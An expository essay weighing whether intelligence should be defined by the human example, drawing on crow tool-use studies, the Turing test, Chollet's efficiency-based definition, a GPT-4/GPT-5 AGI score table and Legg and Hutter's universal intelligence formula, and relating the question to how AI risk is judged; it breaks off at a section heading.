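# Should intelligence be defined by the human example? Animal tool use and the judgement of AI risk

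## What is in dispute, and the terms needed

Intelligence is a name for mental ability, but it has no definition that everyone accepts. Psychologists have mostly studied it by testing people. Biologists who apply the word to animals, and computer scientists who apply it to machines, have to decide what counts as intelligence. One long-running disagreement is over whether a crow or a computer program is intelligent to the extent that it thinks as people do, or whether intelligence is something more general, of which human thinking is one example. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasts of how dangerous AI could become often depend on how intelligent it is or will be.

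### A crow and a piece of wire

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a plastic tube. Researchers already knew that wild crows of her species cut hooked tools from forked twigs, but Betty seemed to have invented a solution to a new problem on the spot. The episode quickly became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

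Fourteen years later, Betty's wire bending looked less remarkable. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, described an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked stick tools, and 10 of the birds deliberately bent the shafts as they worked. Mostly they held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One bird wedged the stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, just as Betty had done with her wire. Betty came from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been repeating a routine she already had. Rutz and colleagues object that the original experiment lacked a control, a version of the task in which the crow had no need to bend the wire. If Betty had bent it anyway, routine would have been the better explanation. Rutz and colleagues do not claim that she understood nothing.

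Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of research on animal tool use, reply that even if Betty was using an old routine, she was applying it to a completely new material and for a new purpose. She also learned later to bend straight aluminium strips and to straighten U-shaped ones. A fixed habit of bending would not explain that, but trial and error might, since she needed multiple trials.

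Nobody disputes what Betty did with the wire, but whether it made her intelligent depends on the definition. The biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, takes cognitive ability to be, roughly, the ability to solve problems with a nervous system. Betty easily meets that definition, whether or not the bending was routine. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, would not call a pigeon intelligent for flying home over more than 100 kilometres, or a person intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution has given most members of the species the skill. On that view the 2016 finding matters a great deal. If evolution has given most New Caledonian crows the skill of bending, Betty's hook starts to look like the pigeon's homing, although only 10 of the 18 wild birds did it.

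Astronomy lecture notes from the University of Maryland use a far higher standard, which is whether crows in the right evolutionary niche could build a civilization that communicates. The lecturer thinks the odds are not good, but admits that it is hard to say exactly where crows fall short. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam say they think people call a behaviour intelligent when it solves a problem in a way they did not expect, and stop calling it intelligent once they get used to it. The way textbooks have treated Betty fits this account fairly well.

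### Four questions that get run together

Arguments about cases like this one mix four questions: what "intelligence" means, how to measure it once the meaning is settled, which beings have it, and what, if anything, follows about the risks of AI.

The meaning of "intelligence" is partly for people to choose, so no experiment on crows will settle it. But some definitions are worse than others, and one way to compare them is to check what each includes and excludes. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, a forum post, tries out several. Defining intelligence as abstract reasoning excludes plants, bacteria and institutions, while defining it as goal-directed behaviour includes missiles and viruses. In arguments over whether AI language models are "really intelligent", the post adds, it is often unclear whether people disagree about the world or about how to use the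 word.

Three positions on the meaning of intelligence are in dispute. Defenders of a *human standard* define or measure intelligence by its likeness to human abilities, or by comparison with them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it without reference to humans, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On the *broad view*, intelligence is many abilities, found in many kinds of living thing and perhaps in machines. The artist James Bridle, quoted in The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), writes that intelligence "has in fact flowered everywhere" on the tree of evolution.

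A test shows only an animal's or machine's *performance*, meaning what it did on the day. The tester usually wants to know its *competence*, meaning what it is able to do. Performance can overstate or understate competence.

An animal may fail a test of something it can do. New Caledonian crows cut some of their tools from the barbed edges of pandanus leaves, and the barbs help only if they face the right way. In one experiment, the crows paid little attention to which way the barbs pointed. St Clair and Rutz (2013), in *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools*, found this puzzling, since a wild crow ought to get more food by holding its tools correctly. In further tests, all eight crows given a plain stick with one straight end and one slightly curved end immediately probed with the curved end. The failure with the barbs was therefore poor evidence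 that the crows generally don't notice the shape of their tools.

An animal may also pass a test without the ability that the tester had in mind. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven captive crows six tasks in which a bird had to use up to three tools in sequence to reach food. Researchers have often read such sequences as a sign of planning or of reasoning by analogy. Wimpenny and colleagues point out that different mental processes could produce the same behaviour, which also makes Betty's wire hard to interpret.

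Which beings are intelligent is a question of fact only once someone has defined intelligence and found a sound test for it. Even then, the answer may not be a simple yes or no. According to Dornhaus, researchers have repeatedly tried and failed to identify a cognitive skill that only humans have. She also finds that an animal's ability in one skill is a poor guide to its ability in others. The reed warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even when the differences are extremely subtle, yet it apparently accepts a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. New Caledonian crows may also have uneven abilities. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, which discusses how closely animals' abilities are correlated, calls the evidence that these crows excel at anything other than tool use "still uncertain".

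Deciding whether something is intelligent also does not settle whether it is dangerous. Desmond and Haslam remark that a virus effectively shut down human movement around the world in 2020 without any notion of what a human is.

### A human standard is not the same as anthropomorphism

*Anthropomorphism* means mistakenly attributing human traits, such as motives or feelings, to something that is not human. Defining intelligence by the human example is a choice of what to compare things with, so calling that definition "anthropomorphic" would be misleading. Someone can reject the human standard and still anthropomorphise.

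A person who finds the human standard parochial may call the sea otter intelligent in its own way because it uses tools. That person may then assume, without noticing, that the otter can also count, plan ahead or recognise itself in a mirror. Desmond and Haslam call this an unwarranted leap. In people these abilities develop together during childhood, so skilful tool use is a good sign of the others, but an otter that uses tools may not have them. Someone who holds strictly to the human standard may deny that the otter is intelligent at all, and so read no human thoughts into it.

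The historian of science Rees, in *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, objects to using humans as the standard for intelligence in both animals and AI. Yet when she proposes to learn from the ways other species experience the world, she concedes that it is "hard not to be anthropomorphic here". Dornhaus, by contrast, uses "human-like intelligence" as a category and thinks only humans have it, but she warns against expecting clever aliens to be as cooperative as people are. She argues that intelligence helps an organism reach its goals but does not determine what those goals will be.

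### Three readings of a claim about tool users

Some supporters of the broad view add that tool-using intelligent life is already widespread, so it makes little sense to reserve the word "intelligence" for humans. The claim can mean at least three things, and good evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

The claim may mean only that many species on Earth use tools. To check this, biologists need to agree on what tool use is (roughly, using an external object to change the form, position or condition of something else) and then watch many animals. The resulting list of tool users will include animals that few people think of as clever, such as digger wasps, which pound their burrows shut with a stone. A long list therefore supports the "tool-using" part of the claim without settling whether these species are "intelligent".

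Many lineages may have come to use tools separately. *Convergent evolution* is the separate evolution of a similar trait in different lineages, as with the wings of birds and bats. Counting the species that share a trait cannot establish convergence, because twenty related species may all have inherited it from one ancestor. A biologist needs a family tree and some reason to think that the shared ancestor lacked the trait. Birds and primates are a better pair to compare than humans and chimpanzees, which are close relatives. Colbourne and Auersperg cite work that associates tool use in both birds and primates with larger brains, or larger brain regions for complex thought, and attributes the parallel to convergent evolution. They also report that New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and the woodpecker finches of the Galápagos all develop basic stick use even if they grow up with no tool-using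 adult to copy. This suggests that the habit has an inherited basis, and finches are not close relatives of crows.

The boldest reading is that intelligent life is common in the universe, but the evidence comes from a single planet. Humans cannot infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily, because only an intelligent species could ask the question, as the essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains. Dornhaus shows that the estimated probability also depends on what counts as a trial. Human-like intelligence appeared in 100% of trials if Earth counts as one trial, but in about one in 10 million if every species counts as one. She expects problem-solving to be common wherever there is life and human-like intelligence to be rare, so whether she thinks the universe is full of intelligent life depends on how intelligence is defined.

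*A Lonely Universe*, published in *Inference*, rejects the argument that traits which evolved many times on Earth are likely to evolve elsewhere. Caution is at least reasonable, because human brains and other animal brains share the same basic cell types and genes, so Earth's lineages are not independent experiments. This question matters to the debate over the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so improbable that dead matter leads to life that spreads through space.

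### Why the definition matters to someone judging AI

The best-known milestone in AI is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches humans over most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. According to Rees, researchers such as Marvin Minsky and Frank Rosenblatt believed in the 1950s and 60s that they would have machines of human-equivalent capacity within a generation. Desmond and Haslam think the search for AGI misses the point, because they see "intelligence" as a label for a jumble of traits that happened to help human ancestors thrive, rather than a single thing that could be built.

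Anyone who treats AGI as the moment to start worrying is relying on a human standard, which could mislead them. An AI system's abilities may be very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and falls far below people elsewhere. There may be no single day on which such a system reaches the human level. A system might also do harm long before it is highly intelligent. *Modelling the Threat from AI* argues that machines which seek energy and reproduce themselves could become invasive and unpredictable well below *superintelligence*, meaning intelligence beyond the human level in virtually every field.

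People also tend to move the line for what counts as intelligence when machines reach it. Desmond and Haslam quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test decisively in 2025, but the achievement barely made the news.

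The rival definitions also have difficulties. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information* argues that if engineers give a language model a memory, internet access, long-term goals and a budget, the underlying model may be about as intelligent as before, while the whole system can achieve far more. Anyone who defines intelligence as success at goals has to specify whether they are scoring the model or the whole system, and a risk assessment should surely look at the whole system. If ants, ferns and chatbots are all intelligent in their own ways, as the broad view holds, then knowing that a system is intelligent barely helps an assessor judge whether to fear it, and the assessor has to examine its abilities one at a time.

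A human standard can also produce too much fear. Rees suggests that people dread AI partly because they picture intelligence as a ladder with themselves at the top, so a machine that climbs past them seems to be usurping their place. An AI system need not aim to take anyone's place, and if it doesn't, this particular fear is mistaken. But a powerful system that is indifferent to people could still do them great harm.

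## The case for taking human beings as the standard

People disagree about whether crows are intelligent, but nobody seriously doubts that humans are. Defenders of a human standard therefore see humans as the obvious fixed point to measure from. They can still accept that something other than humans is intelligent, or that something could be more intelligent than a human.

### Turing's imitation game

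Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaced it with a game. He observed that if "machine" and "think" were defined by how people normally use the words, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, although the man can claim to be the woman just as easily. A machine then takes over the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine playing as with the man. The Turing test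 most people know today is a simplified version of this game.

Players in the game type their answers, so a machine isn't marked down for how it looks or sounds. The pass mark is also fairly modest, since the machine only has to deceive as well as a human would.

People arguably judge each other in much the same way. Nobody can look inside another person's mind. According to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, people credit others with minds because they are indistinguishable from themselves in all the relevant respects. If that is enough for other people, it's hard to see why a machine should have to meet a stricter test. But it is difficult to decide which respects are relevant. Turing settled for written conversation, while Harnad thinks that handling symbols is not enough for having a mind, however sensible the results look.

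### Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficient learning

Some defenders of a human standard reject Turing's imitation game. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a "red herring" because it leaves the measuring to judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. He wants a definition that researchers can use to compare machines with each other and with people.

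Chollet separates intelligence from skill. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but researchers then realised that building it had taught them very little about human thought. OpenAI later trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

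A developer can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, either by writing knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it more training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of past situations in a game and handles each new situation by using the response that suited the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, that program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything else.

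This makes it seem more reasonable to change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, using abilities that would also help with other things. A machine may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for other tasks. On Chollet's view, people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue were not necessarily being unfair, because the intelligence on display was that of its engineers.

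He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Measuring it takes four things:

- a scope, meaning the range of tasks that count
- the system's priors, meaning the knowledge it had before it started
- its experience, meaning how much practice it got
- the difficulty of generalizing, meaning how far the new situations go beyond what the practice covered

If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A system that needs far more practice than another to reach the same skill is less intelligent.

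Chollet's formal model separates skill from intelligence by attributing skill to a program and intelligence to the system that writes it. A task produces situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. The system writes a "skill program" to respond to the situations, and during training it uses the feedback to revise the program. The evaluator then tests the program on new situations.

Chollet's definition can also be applied to animals. A biologist using it to judge Betty's wire hook would ask how much of the bending routine she had inherited, how many trials she needed, and how different garden wire is from a twig. Biologists later argued about roughly these points.

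### Why Chollet thinks the standard has to be human

Humans enter Chollet's definition of intelligence only when someone has to choose which tasks it covers. His argument for choosing human tasks starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two problem-solving algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can beat chance only by suiting some kinds of problem better than others, so nothing is intelligent across all possible tasks.

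Chollet recognises that the theorem doesn't prove much about people by itself, because it gives equal weight to every problem, including those that would never come up in a universe like this one. He relies more on evidence that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest route. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones much less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

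Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well in one athletic test tend to do well in others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can do far more than life on the savanna required, including swimming across lakes and playing basketball, though they are still unfit for almost all of the universe. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited sense.

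A tester therefore has to pick a scope, and Chollet says human tasks are the only one researchers can currently "meaningfully approach". He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale, and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary. He acknowledges the risk of prejudice. People have a poor record, he says, of recognising intelligence in other cultures and in animals, and they tend to overlook something as complex as an octopus's camouflage because they can't relate to it.

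The argument shows that a test of intelligence needs some scope, but not that the scope must always be human. Chollet chooses human tasks because researchers understand them and because the field of AI set out to build something comparable to a person. Those are good reasons for testing a machine meant to do human work. Someone studying crows could reasonably choose the tasks of a crow's life instead, and the No Free Lunch theorem would not count against that choice.

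Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver has to work out the rule behind puzzles made of grids. To make the comparison between people and machines fair, the puzzles require only knowledge that humans probably have from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act on goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and some basic geometry. The puzzles don't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn them. Chollet thinks other animals, especially primates, share most of the inborn knowledge, even though his standard is human.

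*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this to confirm Chollet's approach. The finding does confirm that accuracy alone hides large differences between systems. But the survey compares performance with the cost of running a system, while Chollet's definition counts the knowledge and practice that went into it.

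*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning alone, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object to this doubt, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

### A human test battery for machines

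Chollet's definition does not specify when a machine has reached the human level, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues start from humans because they consider humans the only existing example of general intelligence.

Psychologists have spent over a century working out what human intelligence consists of. They give many people a range of tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, since each group may reflect an underlying ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about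 "general intelligence" mostly without referring to this work, even though psychologists already had a definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each of them 10% of the total, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. They graded two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
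|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what is known | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

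Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to judge whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Another is a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer the rule from feedback. GPT-5 got no credit for that kind of adaptation, although it got full marks for mathematics. The tasks are not a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand, and two graders may reach different scores. The 57% is GPT-5's score from October 2025 and is a poor guide to later models.

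The zeros for storing new information are the most striking result. A person can answer questions today about a story they heard yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues say that models without this ability have a kind of "amnesia", which developers work around by giving the model huge amounts of text at once or letting it search external sources.

Equal weighting makes such a gap easy to miss. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scored 90% on speed would gain nine points towards AGI even if it remembered nothing between sessions. He doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say that other weightings could be reasonable, a single total could mislead, and testers should publish the whole profile.

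A more basic worry is that the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), evidence that the tests work on humans cannot settle this. In humans the tested abilities tend to go together, which is partly why psychologists speak of general intelligence. A person with full marks for mathematics and none for storing new information would probably be a neurological patient. GPT-5 has that profile, so a total score that summarises a person fairly well may summarise a machine badly.

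The score still has some use because its profile of ten abilities shows where a model falls short of people, which a bare claim about AGI does not. But it was not meant to mark the point where danger begins. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to engineer a pandemic, for example, could arrive before or after AGI.

### How the human standard can let machines in

A few months later, four academics took the individual human as their standard and reached a very different verdict. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current large language models (LLMs) already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, quotes the lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current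 LLMs do too".

If human beings are the standard, an intelligent machine needs breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. It does not have to know everything or do every mental task, because nobody can. It also does not have to work like a human brain or surpass human beings.

Chen and colleagues then set out evidence in three tiers, from lowest to highest. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. Few humans reach the third, so requiring it of a machine before calling it intelligent holds the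 machine to a higher standard than people.

Chen and colleagues answer objections by comparing language models with people. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence. Language models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, quotes Chen and colleagues as wanting to "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases", which here means not holding it against a machine that it lacks something only humans happen to have. They think language models meet the human standard if people apply it consistently.

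One study scores GPT-5 at 57%, while another finds that AGI has arrived. The models may have improved in between, but much of the difference comes from which human each study uses as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered all ten areas, a much higher bar than having been to college. Plenty of intelligent adults would fall short. A person with severe amnesia might lose all ten points for storing new information, but few people would say they had no general intelligence. The reasoning about Hawking's body seems to apply to memory too.

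Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence makes the conclusion of Chen and colleagues harder to accept. An olympiad medal is good evidence of general ability in a teenager, who can only have practised so much, but weaker evidence in a machine that has had vastly more practice. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they have since revised to answer Chen and colleagues, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. Test questions have turned up in the text used to train models, and because developers do not publish that text, outsiders cannot correct the scores for this exposure.

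This objection is serious, but it weakens individual results more than the overall case. Exposure can explain one medal quite easily, but it is a less convincing explanation for competence at many unrelated tasks, including ones that users make up on the spot. Still, Chen and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they could show how efficiently the models learn something new.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the article, also criticises it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". For many people, the second phrase names a milestone they associate with expectations about jobs or danger. Someone could accept that a chatbot is as generally intelligent as some people without believing that this milestone has been reached.

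### French's seagull

Robert French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) contains a parable about philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The philosophers try to define flying, but each definition they consider also covers something that doesn't fly. A thrown pebble moves through the air, clouds stay up, and penguins have wings and feathers. They give up on a definition and agree on a test. They will watch a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and if they can never tell which is which, they will say the machine can fly.

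The test correctly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rules out helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks the Turing test has the same fault. He accepts that a machine that passed it would be intelligent, but he thinks an extremely intelligent machine could fail because its answers were not thoroughly human. The Turing test also makes no allowance for degrees of intelligence, although most people would say that a dog is more intelligent than a sparrow and less intelligent than a child.

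French suggested that a judge could identify such a machine by asking how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would say it was terrible, because it half-consciously reminds them of words like "ugly" and "blob". The judge could poll people beforehand and see which candidate's ratings came closer to theirs. French argued that only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass. A decade later, in *Peeking behind the screen*, he called even Turing's original test "too hard and too anthropocentric".

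Others thought that a machine could pick up these associations from text. In 2001 Turney claimed that a simple program could answer French's questions by counting how often words appear together on 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on simple examples. But Johnson reports that when GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. French's prediction now looks doubtful, even if a judge with poll results would be harder to fool. His complaint about the test does not depend on the prediction, because a judge who asks about cereal names is finding out whether a candidate is human, not whether it is intelligent.

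The best reply is that a standard of comparison need not require the same mechanism, or even the same behaviour. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish *human-like* intelligence, which works by processes comparable to those of people, from *human-level* intelligence, which achieves comparable results. The islanders could have used the seagull as a yardstick for how far, how fast and how accurately something flies, without asking whether it flaps its wings. An aeroplane would easily beat a gull on speed and distance but do much worse at landing on a mast.

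Chollet mostly uses humans as a yardstick of this kind, as do Chen and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues do too, but they give a model no credit for storing memories if it relies instead on a very long text in its context window. This seems a little like penalising the model for using a different method from humans. They defend this by arguing that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a test made of such tasks would expose the weakness, and the tester would not need to consider how the model remembers.

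The reply only partly answers French's objection, because someone still has to choose what to measure. A list of tasks drawn from the life of a gull would include diving for fish, but probably not carrying 300 passengers across an ocean. Similarly, a human standard can't measure abilities that humans lack. French's islanders guarded against this problem by agreeing in advance that failing their test proved nothing. Anyone using a human standard could do the same, treating a high score as evidence of intelligence and a low one as inconclusive.

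French thought it might be better to discuss general intelligence in terms of forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment, which is close to what Chollet proposed 29 years later. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, goes further and wants to replace the existing definitions, which he considers too centred on humans to compare people with AI fairly. Yet he also wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing when someone compares two machines as when someone compares two people. He would reject a definition based on 100-metre running times, however exact, because nobody uses the word that way. So even a definition that leaves humans out has to stay fairly close to how people use the word, and they have mostly used it about each other.

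## The case for defining intelligence without reference to humans

French's islanders gave up on defining flight and compared everything with a seagull instead. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and didn't think human tests could provide one. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and some intelligence tests include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Animal tests can also mislead, because rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, and a tester who relies on sight may underrate them.

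Legg and Hutter still started from well-known expert definitions of human intelligence, but kept only the features that could apply to any system. This gave them a one-sentence definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* here is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can give it treats until it works out what earns them.

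One of their examples is a guessing game. The environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and if the guess is right the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess and almost any other problem fit the same scheme.

The environment determines what earns a reward, so the definition leaves open which goals an intelligent agent will have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does much the same in his orthogonality thesis.

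The definition also leaves open how the agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Many people would deny that this machine is intelligent, and Chollet would probably credit the skill to its builder. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" how it works, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. They also give no credit for using fewer resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just for having a smaller brain. They do give credit for learning quickly from experience, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning.

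### The formula

To turn the sentence into a number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Each environment can pay out a total reward of at most 1.
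- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
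- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its *universal intelligence*.

K is Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which the tester would mark wrong. An agent that bets on simple patterns should therefore do well on average, though it may be unlucky in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, so an intelligent player has learned to say yes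 by the thirteenth note, but this time the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Scoring agents over many environments reduces the effect of such luck.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting does go well beyond the principle. It may be wise to try simple explanations first, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for nearly all of the score. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score.

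The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. One that acts at random scores very low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, which would miss even the simplest pattern outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

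Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score on their formula. People should manage extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is set up to process information from the senses, and the formula uses abstract symbols. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If that is true, many people would surely conclude that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

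### Changing the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are 2 bits and 5 bits long. Their weights are 2^(−2), or 0.25, and 2^(−5), or about 0.031. Agent A does well in the simpler environment and badly in the other. Agent B is mediocre in the simpler one and perfect in the other.

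| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 = 0.228, well above B's score. The second machine swaps the two complexities, so environment 1 needs 5 bits and environment 2 needs 2. B's score is then five times A's, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

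Machines can differ in this way because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares reference machines that resemble the languages Lisp and Prolog. The Lisp-like machine would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and the Prolog-like machine would give more weight to environments built on logical rules.

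Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity usually worry less about this, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, and a few hundred extra bits hardly matter if K is in the millions. But Legg and Hutter put K in an exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changed each weight in the example eightfold, and a difference of 20 bits could change a weight about a millionfold.

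Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem could get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any version of AIXI, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If it gets 99.9%, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

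Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as anyone likes. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already noted that the right choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment.

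### Whether human preferences come back in

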